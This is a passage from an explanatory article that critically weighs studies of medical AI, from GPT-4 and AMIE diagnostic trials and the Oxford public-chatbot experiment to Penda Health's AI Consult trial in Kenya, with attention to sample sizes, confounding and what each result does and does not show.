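In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

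These doctors could look things up, so they were much less handicapped than Microsoft's first group. The vignettes were based on real patients and had been in use since the 1990s, but researchers had kept them unpublished to preserve their value as a test, so the AI is unlikely to have memorised them.

Six patients are too few to support a general claim, as are the two behind ChatGPT Health's 52%. Graders also gave points for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis and for proposing next steps. A model writes these out in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may know them and not bother to type them. The researchers wrote the prompt when GPT-4 worked alone, but the doctors had no training in how to use it, so part of the gap between 92% and 76% could reflect skill at prompting.

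The second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), moved from diagnosis to management, which means deciding what to do next when there may be no single right answer. Goh and colleagues randomised 92 physicians to work through five cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors without GPT-4 scored 35.7%, doctors with it scored 43.0%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. This time, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, but they took around two minutes longer per case than doctors without it.

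The two trials used the same model, GPT-4, and similar participants, but the doctors gained almost nothing from it in one trial and nearly everything it had to offer in the other. Neither result is enough to support a general rule about doctors and AI.

According to the o1 preprint, o1 scored 86% on the management cases, about twice GPT-4's result. It also scored 97% on the six diagnostic cases, where there was little room left to improve, but it did no better than GPT-4 at estimating how likely a disease was before and after a test. The 2025 management result therefore badly understates what a newer model can do on the same cases, and studies of 2024 models probably understate what models can do in late 2026.

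### Managing a whole simulated case

Tests of Google's AMIE, a research system built for medical conversation, come closer to care over several visits than tests of a single diagnosis do. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu and colleagues (2025) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 multi-visit scenarios. Actors played the patients and typed to either AMIE or a doctor. Specialists who didn't know whose management plans they were judging rated AMIE's reasoning at least as good as the doctors' overall, and its choices of treatments and tests more precise.

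Doctors in the AMIE study could question the patient, which the GPT-4 trials did not allow, but only by typing. Primary care physicians normally talk to patients, observe them and examine them, and few practise by text chat, while AMIE works only in text. The scenarios were new, so AMIE could not have memorised them, but the researchers designed them around British clinical guidelines, and AMIE is built to look guidelines up. A high mark for following guidelines shows that it does so well. Patients with three conditions whose guidelines conflict would be a harder test.

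Nature published a paper on another such system, MIRA, in 2026. Its developers used a program to play the patient and scored MIRA on diagnosis, ordering procedures and recording the medicines the patient took before admission. Testing more of the job is a clear improvement on asking for one diagnosis. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, call for this kind of test, with scores for reasoning, safety throughout the process and sensible use of resources.

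Unlike real patients, actors and programs that play patients have a script, which lists their symptoms and contains what the doctor needs to find out. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients.

### From the right diagnosis to the right care

These studies give strong evidence that, when a written case has a diagnosis, the best AI systems name it more often than generalist doctors working alone from the same text. More than one team has found this, and the result holds on very recent cases and on real hospital records. The results on private emergency charts are hard to explain if the models only repeat memorised textbook answers.

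Nori and colleagues point out, however, that none of the NEJM patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor with vague symptoms and ten have a rare disease. A system with MAI-DxO's hit rate would find about eight of them. If it also wrongly suspected a rare disease in 5% of the other 990, there would be about 50 false alarms, and only one in seven of its rare diagnoses would be right. If it did so in 1%, nearly half would be right, but its score on the NEJM cases would be the same at either rate.

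Both false alarms and thoroughness lead to more tests. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. MAI-DxO was built to avoid this, and the 2025 paper reports record accuracy and savings of 20% compared with doctors, but these results come from different settings of the system.

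| 2025 version, NEJM cases | Accuracy | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 20% | $2,963 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, set for highest accuracy | 86% | $7,184 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |

The tests MAI-DxO ordered at its most accurate setting cost 2.4 times as much as those the doctors ordered. The cheaper setting is more impressive, because it cut that cost by two-thirds and lost only about six percentage points of accuracy. These are list prices for tests in a simulation, though, and they leave out the wait for a scan, the risk of a biopsy and the possibility that a patient will refuse one.

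The o1 researchers also note that a model can get the top diagnosis right and still recommend things the patient does not need. They do not think their results show that AI is ready to practise without a doctor. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with those of doctors treating real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied the emergency records for both Science papers.

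## What happens when patients type for themselves

In the contests between AI and doctors, a doctor, an actor or a computer program supplied the patient's story. Someone ill at home has to write that story without knowing which details matter, and then decide what to do about the reply. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients say and what a model needs the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history, and the paper cites a classic outpatient study to show how much the history contributes to diagnosis. For 66 of 80 new patients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the one they finally accepted.

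### An experiment with borrowed illnesses

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people type for themselves. The mostly Oxford University team registered its design and analysis plan in advance. Between August and October 2024, it recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Answering as if they were the patient, participants chose a level of care on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

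Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the combined list.

The team randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

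| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in a chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

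The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people with chatbots did. Its odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.76 times as high, which implies that at most about 48% of its answers were right.

The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Across all four, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Bean and colleagues write in their public summary that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results support this for naming the illness, but not for deciding where to go for care.

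In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes from this experiment and the ChatGPT Health audit that patients should not use publicly available models for diagnosis or triage. For triage, that advice makes sense only if patients have a better alternative, and in this experiment searching the web was no better.

### Where the right answer went missing

On average across the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 94.9% of the answers the models gave alone, 68.6% of their chats with participants, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers. The first drop is about 26 percentage points and the second is at least 34, so more than half of the loss came after a chatbot had named a relevant condition.

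To understand the losses, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how severe it was or how often it came, all of which can point to gallstones.

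Bean and colleagues also reproduce two chats about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The messages differed in an important detail, because sudden onset is a sign of a bleed. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so lying down in a dark room was dangerous advice for either patient.

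Other errors were unrelated to missing symptoms. In one chat, the model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number, although the participants were in Britain. In another, it focused its answer on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were incidental to the case. Some users recovered from such mistakes. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, the participant redirected the chat and identified the right condition.

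Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were right, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. Participants therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

In Science News's *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory behind the experiment, said that AI has the medical knowledge "but people struggle to get useful advice from it". His explanation fits the results for naming conditions better than the triage results. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, and Llama 3 on its own was not significantly better than the people using it.

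The scoring may also exaggerate the first drop. An answer needed only one match to count as correct, so the models' tendency to write long lists would help them most when they answered alone. This does not affect the comparison with the control group, because people wrote the final answers in both groups.

Afterwards, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. If real users react the same way, recommendations can spread even when the advice hasn't helped anyone decide what to do.

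### Old models and healthy participants

All three models date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Better medical knowledge alone would barely change the result for naming conditions, because GPT-4o already scored 94.7% when given all the facts. A newer model could still help by asking more questions or saying clearly which possibility matters most. It could also be better at triage, where the older models had plenty of room to improve. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, but say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores would help real users.

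The control group is out of date too. AI summaries in search results were still limited in 2024, so a control group told to search the web today might well read an AI's answer first.

The participants were also acting. They earned £2.25 each and had no pain or fear to motivate them. A real patient can also answer questions that the script doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse after a meal. But the participants had the relevant symptoms written out in front of them, which many patients don't. The control group was acting too, so low motivation does not easily explain why people with chatbots did worse at naming conditions.

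A more serious limit is that the scenarios described common conditions, including colds and hay fever, which many people can recognise without help. A chatbot might help more when the illness is rare, as in the story of Alex's tethered cord.

Letting another AI play the patient would be the cheapest way to repeat the experiment with newer models. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results showed no relationship to which scenarios people found hard. Testing how well people will use a new model therefore requires human participants.

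*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied people with symptoms of their own. It tested one remedy for the first loss, though it did not repeat the Oxford experiment. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the Google team randomly assigned US users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. One version let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four were set up to draw out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

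Chatbot versions that asked standard medical-history questions included the diagnosis users said they had received from a health professional among their first five suggestions in 78% of cases. Versions that chose their own questions did so in 72%. On average, the four versions that interviewed users were 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover some of the missing information by asking for it. But only 1,228 people, fewer than one in ten, reported a professional's diagnosis, so nobody knows how accurate the chatbot was for the rest.

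SymptomAI's accuracy figures also cover only the chatbot's list of possible conditions. Their counterpart in the Oxford study is the 68.6% of chats in which a relevant condition came up, rather than the 34.5% of answers in which a participant named one. Breda and colleagues did not test whether users picked the right suggestion or went to the right place for care.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE, which had matched or beaten primary care doctors in consultations with actors, also leads the interview itself. It asks about symptoms, summarises them for the patient to correct, and only then suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried it with patients of a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess. Peter Brodeur was also lead author of the o1 study at the same hospital.

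One hundred adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before a booked urgent care visit for a non-emergency problem. A physician watched each chat live through screen-sharing, with orders to stop it if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, if the chat caused serious distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician at the visit received the transcript and a summary.

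The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats for safety reasons, but they made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet.

Zero safety stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 stops in a million chats, even among patients selected in the same way. If 3% of such chats needed a stop, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048).

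Two patients missed their visits, which left 98 for the accuracy analysis. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis for each.

| Position of the final diagnosis in AMIE's list | Patients (of 98) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 | 90% |

These figures count very close matches as correct. They may also slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the clinicians could read its list before they made their own diagnoses. Clinicians who had read the material said in 57% of their 44 survey responses that the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for that group. Those cases may have been easier, or some clinicians may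 have adopted AMIE's suggestion. AMIE's accuracy was still high for the 46 patients with a confirming test, so clinicians adopting its suggestions is unlikely to explain most of the result.

Physicians then rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the clinicians, without labels. The ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were rated more practical and more cost-effective. With only 98 patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference in safety. The blinding was also imperfect, since the raters offered a guess about the author in 84% of cases and about 70% of those guesses were right.

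The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record and AMIE's notes, while AMIE had only the chat. It is impressive that AMIE came close to them with less information, but this doesn't show how it compares with clinicians who haven't seen its work, or whether patients fared better for using it. Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), acknowledges that without a controlled comparison the study supports no quantitative claim about AMIE's efficacy.

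### Who could not be among the hundred

The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Before inviting anyone, the researchers excluded people whom the clinic's triage staff judged to need emergency care. They also excluded pregnant patients and those with a mental health complaint. Participants had to be established patients of the practice with an account on its website, have English as their main language, and use a computer rather than a phone.

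The lack of emergencies matters most, because without them the study cannot measure AMIE's sensitivity. A chatbot that never sent anyone to hospital could have finished this study with the same clean record. If 20 of every 1,000 people who consult such a system at home needed emergency care, the study's results would be compatible with AMIE catching all 20 or missing all 20. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle such patients in the real world has not been studied.

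Even here, screening missed two patients with a pregnancy-related or mental health concern. Their concerns came up during the chat because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. The researchers counted them as ineligible and left them out of the 100, but a public chatbot would have had to respond to both.

People who decline a chatbot may differ from those who accept, but this doesn't necessarily bias the results in AMIE's favor. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, while only 39% of participants gave their age as 50 or over. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. The study had too few such patients to show whether AMIE does worse with them or helps them more than most by putting a complicated history in order.

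Every participant had a physician watching and an appointment with a clinician within days. If AMIE had wrongly reassured someone, the physician could have corrected it within minutes, and the clinician could have done so at the appointment. The safety result therefore applies to AMIE with two layers of human checking.

### Assigned illnesses and real ones

| | Oxford experiment | AMIE study |
|---|---|---|
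| Who typed | Members of the public, playing a patient | Patients with their own symptoms |
| Who led the chat | Mostly the user | AMIE |
| Emergencies | Included | Screened out |
| Comparison group | Yes | No |
| Who chose the next step | The participant | A clinician |

AMIE's 90% and the Oxford participants' 34.5% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that newer AI has solved the problem. AMIE's figure is how often the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of up to seven. The closest Oxford figure is the 68.6% of chats that mentioned a relevant condition, but even that comparison is loose because the patients, illnesses and list lengths all differed.

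Together, the SymptomAI and AMIE studies make it plausible that a chatbot can get most of the information it needs from a patient if it conducts a proper interview. Neither study measured the second loss, which occurs when a person has to turn a list of suggestions into a decision. In Boston, a clinician took over at that point. A patient who had only AMIE's list and acted on the first suggestion would have had the wrong diagnosis 44% of the time, though a wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right place for care.

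The Oxford experiment did measure that decision, but with people who were not ill. A randomised trial with real patients would combine the strengths of the two designs, and such trials are practical. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes one that gave some outpatients access to a chatbot and compared them with others without one, with more than 5,800 completed visits in each group. But those patients also saw a doctor, and it is harder to study someone alone at home, with no appointment, deciding whether to go to hospital.

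## One clinical tool judged by story, internal study and randomised trial

In some clinics in Kenya, a health worker examines the patient and writes the notes, and an AI system called AI Consult checks them. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, developed the system. Versions of it have been the subject of a testimonial, a company study and a randomised trial.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and can diagnose and prescribe independently. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Consult fits into a visit. Whenever the officer finishes typing in a main field of the electronic record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford experiment.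 The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still reject the advice.

The model can use only what is in the record. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged that the patient's blood test also showed anaemia, and the officer added that diagnosis. If the officer had not ordered the test, the model would have had no result to flag.

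### The infant with a heart murmur

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a National Public Radio report, the tool then displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a possible sign of a congenital heart defect, which she says she would have missed "on any other day." A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment, and the boy may need surgery.

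This is better evidence than most patients' testimonials because Njeri has the training to recognise what she heard, and Penda logs both the notes and the model's replies, so someone could check the exchange, which nobody could do in the bromide case. It is harder to know how often such an alert leads to anything. Fever alone speeds up the heart, so AI Consult may well give similar advice about many feverish babies with healthy hearts. Njeri's rough estimate is that the recommendations are helpful about half the time, and she says the rest are seldom wrong.

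Korom and colleagues describe another infant, who came in early in 2025 with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The software did not yet display alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Someone could cite this case to show that the AI was right, or that correct advice was not enough to save the child.

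### The study by Penda and OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI paid for it, helped to analyse it, and selected the 108 physicians who judged the quality of care. These physicians read the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

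Random assignment and blinded judges make this study much stronger evidence than a comparison of visits before and after a launch, and they limit how much OpenAI's interest could have influenced the ratings. But the physicians were judging notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it. They couldn't tell from the notes alone whether a clinician forgot to ask about a symptom or asked and didn't write down the answer. The largest improvement, a 32% drop in errors, was in history-taking, where this problem is greatest.

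Judges who rated the same visit also disagreed a lot about treatment errors, with a kappa of only 0.22, not far above chance. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so it doesn't explain the improvement, but it leaves some doubt about what counts as an error.

The published reductions imply that the judges found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those without AI Consult and 3.8% of those with it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the errors evidently did not stop people from feeling better within about a week. The calls reached only 39% of patients, so nobody knows how the others were doing.

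Patients' behaviour can be a very misleading measure of quality. Among patients who received medicines that the judges considered inappropriate, 7.9% went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicines they felt they needed.

Reviewers also reached different conclusions about the safety of the AI's advice. In 2024 Penda's quality team checked 100 responses from an earlier version, which gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, and found none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 responses from the same version and considered 115 of them (7.8%) harmful. In 67 of those cases, clinicians put at least part of the harmful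 advice in their final notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

Penda's team had 99 usable cases. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck is unlikely to explain why the team found none. But the panel had major safety concerns about only 37 responses (2.5%), and at that rate the chance would be about 8%. Penda's team may have had a stricter definition of "unsafe".

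### A trial that followed the patients

The randomised trial enrolled its first patient on 22 April 2025, four days after the internal study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. Three of the 15 authors work at Penda, and two of those three hold stock options, so the trial was not fully independent of the company. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis.

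The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) had said before enrolment began that the trial would look at return visits and emergency care, so a later switch to a more favourable measure would have been obvious. Research assistants who did not know which officers had AI Consult phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and lost contact with only 90. Two physicians from an independent panel of six then judged each reported event.

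Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The table gives odds ratios adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. A ratio below 1 means the result was less common with AI Consult.

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
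| More appropriate recorded diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| More appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| More comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |

### More failures but lower odds

The first row looks like a mistake because the group with AI Consult had eight more treatment failures and about 8% higher unadjusted odds of failure, but 23% lower adjusted odds.

The likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest, had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without. Pipeline had 90 with it and 585 without. Randomly assigning 103 officers is much less likely to produce balanced groups than randomly assigning thousands of patients. If the clinics where AI Consult was common also had more failures for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. An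 example with invented numbers shows the effect.

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 12 of 600 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 43 of 1,200 (3.6%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |

Patients do better with AI in each clinic but worse in the combined total, because most of the AI patients attended the clinic with more failures. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. Adjusting for individual officers also keeps one busy officer with many failures from swaying the total.

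Agweyu and colleagues do not publish the number of failures at each clinic, so nobody outside the team can confirm that this is what happened. The adjustment is sensible and was part of the main analysis. Still, a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves less confidence than one that also appears in the raw counts.

Even the adjusted result is inconclusive. The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Most of that range favours AI Consult, so the trial gives some reason to suspect a small benefit, but it does not rule out no effect or a slight harm. It does make a large benefit unlikely. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, an odds ratio of about 0.49, which is just outside the interval.

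The comparison may also understate the benefit of AI Consult, because the officers without it already had experience with AI. Clinicians had used the earlier button version in 47% of consultations in the summer of 2024, and some had probably used the newer version in the internal study. During that study, clinicians with AI Consult began to make fewer mistakes even before an alert appeared. If that improvement lasted, it would have helped both groups in the trial.

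The evidence on safety is weaker than the trial's abstract suggests. The abstract calls the AI assistance "safe", and the independent reviewers did not attribute any hospital admission or death to it. But the analysis included only 31 such events, and the interval for the AI's effect on their odds runs from a 70% reduction to almost a doubling. The paper cautions that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harms.

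### Why better notes may not change the outcome

The panel rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in 2,000 visits, and all three were clearly better with AI Consult. If 60% of diagnoses were appropriate without AI Consult, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise that to about 72%. The result supports the internal study's main finding, with different judges and without OpenAI's involvement in the analysis. This is the trial that Ranji cites against the JAMA essay.

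One explanation is that most of these patients would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people in primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves. Treatment failed for only 2% of patients without AI Consult, so even a perfect tool could have prevented no more than 20 failures per 1,000 patients. The internal study found about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits, while the trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Both could be true if only about one in 14 of the avoided errors would have led to a failure within two weeks.

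Another explanation is that care improved less than the notes did. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, officers made the correct decision about antibiotics for 42% with AI Consult and 46% without it. Of the patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment with AI Consult and 24% without it. The groups were small and neither difference was statistically significant, but neither points to the improvement the ratings suggested. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of gap for a similar tool in Nigeria, where doctors who only read the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, while doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

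AI Consult seemed to save a little money. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents. The spending comparison was not planned in advance, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### How many patients a clear answer would take

Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, told National Public Radio that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A standard formula shows why the number is so large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one rate, p₁, to another, p₂, at the usual level of significance, a trial needs roughly

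patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The formula squares the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. For a fall from 2% to 1%, it gives about 2,300 patients per group. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so the researchers multiplied the number of patients by a design effect of 1.5. The table uses the same multiplier throughout.

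| Difference to detect | Total patients, both groups |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.0% | about 7,000 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| Hospital admission or death falls from 0.4% to 0.3% | about 164,000 |

The trial's target of 9,000 was enough for the first row, with some allowance for dropouts. Its best estimate of the benefit, five fewer failures per 1,000, corresponds to the second row. Mateen's 139,000 seems to refer to events as rare as those in the third. Agweyu and colleagues write that detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. PATH had paid two outside academics to work out the numbers for serious adverse events.

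A trial of about 32,000 patients, roughly three times the size of this one, could probably settle whether AI Consult prevents treatment failures at the estimated rate. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so it has enough patients, but getting everyone's consent and phoning them all twice would be difficult. The team decided not to extend the trial because of the logistics and cost.

### When the officers overruled the red alerts

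The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. It judged that officers were unjustified in 716 of their 1,000 decisions to follow or reject the advice.

| What the officer did | Alerts | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 15 (8%) |
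| Followed it partly | 573 | 487 (85%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 214 (92%) |

The 72% applies only to visits with a red alert, and most of it comes from cases where officers followed only part of the advice. If the panel had accepted all of those, the figure would have been 23%. Officers may also have had good reasons they did not record, such as a medicine being out of stock or too expensive for the patient. Even so, they rejected the advice completely in almost a quarter of cases, and the panel nearly always thought they were wrong.

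The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice that officers often did not follow. During the internal study, Penda had coached clinicians and shown them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among those without it. The trial added no such incentives, so AI Consult might do more for patients in a clinic that pushed its staff to act on the alerts. These results don't show that the AI would do better without the officers, since it relied on them to examine the patients and write the notes.

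### What each kind of evidence would suggest by itself

AI Consult probably does catch dangerous conditions that clinicians miss, as Njeri's story suggests, but the story alone can't show how often this happens or how many alerts are useless.

Someone who read only about the internal study would believe the tool was already making patients better off. *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (Park, 2025), published in TIME magazine, reported the 16% and 13% reductions but omitted the follow-up calls, which OpenAI's announcement included. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told Park that the findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda". The trial had finished enrolling patients six days earlier, and its results would not be available for almost a year.

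Readers could misread the trial in either direction. Its abstract says that AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure", which they could take as proof that the tool doesn't work. Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, although there were more failures with AI Consult. The 23% was the decrease in the adjusted odds of failure.

A reader who trusted only the trial's main outcome would also miss benefits that take longer than two weeks to appear. If Njeri had sent the boy home and his cold had cleared up, his visit would probably have counted as a success in the trial, even though his heart defect was still undiagnosed. A physician reading the notes might have spotted the fast heartbeat and marked the visit as an error.

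## Outcomes of diagnostic AI in routine use

The Kenyan trial was too small to settle whether AI Consult prevents treatment failures. Researchers have studied some other diagnostic systems on tens or hundreds of thousands of people in ordinary care. Most of these systems help to read mammograms, monitor hospital records for signs of infection or analyse heart sounds, and are not chatbots.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

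In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who were later diagnosed with cancer between screenings. Two radiologists then checked whether the system had marked the right spot. One team member worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which makes AI software for reading mammograms. Because every woman in the study had cancer, the results could suggest how many missed tumours AI might catch, but not how many healthy women it would wrongly flag.

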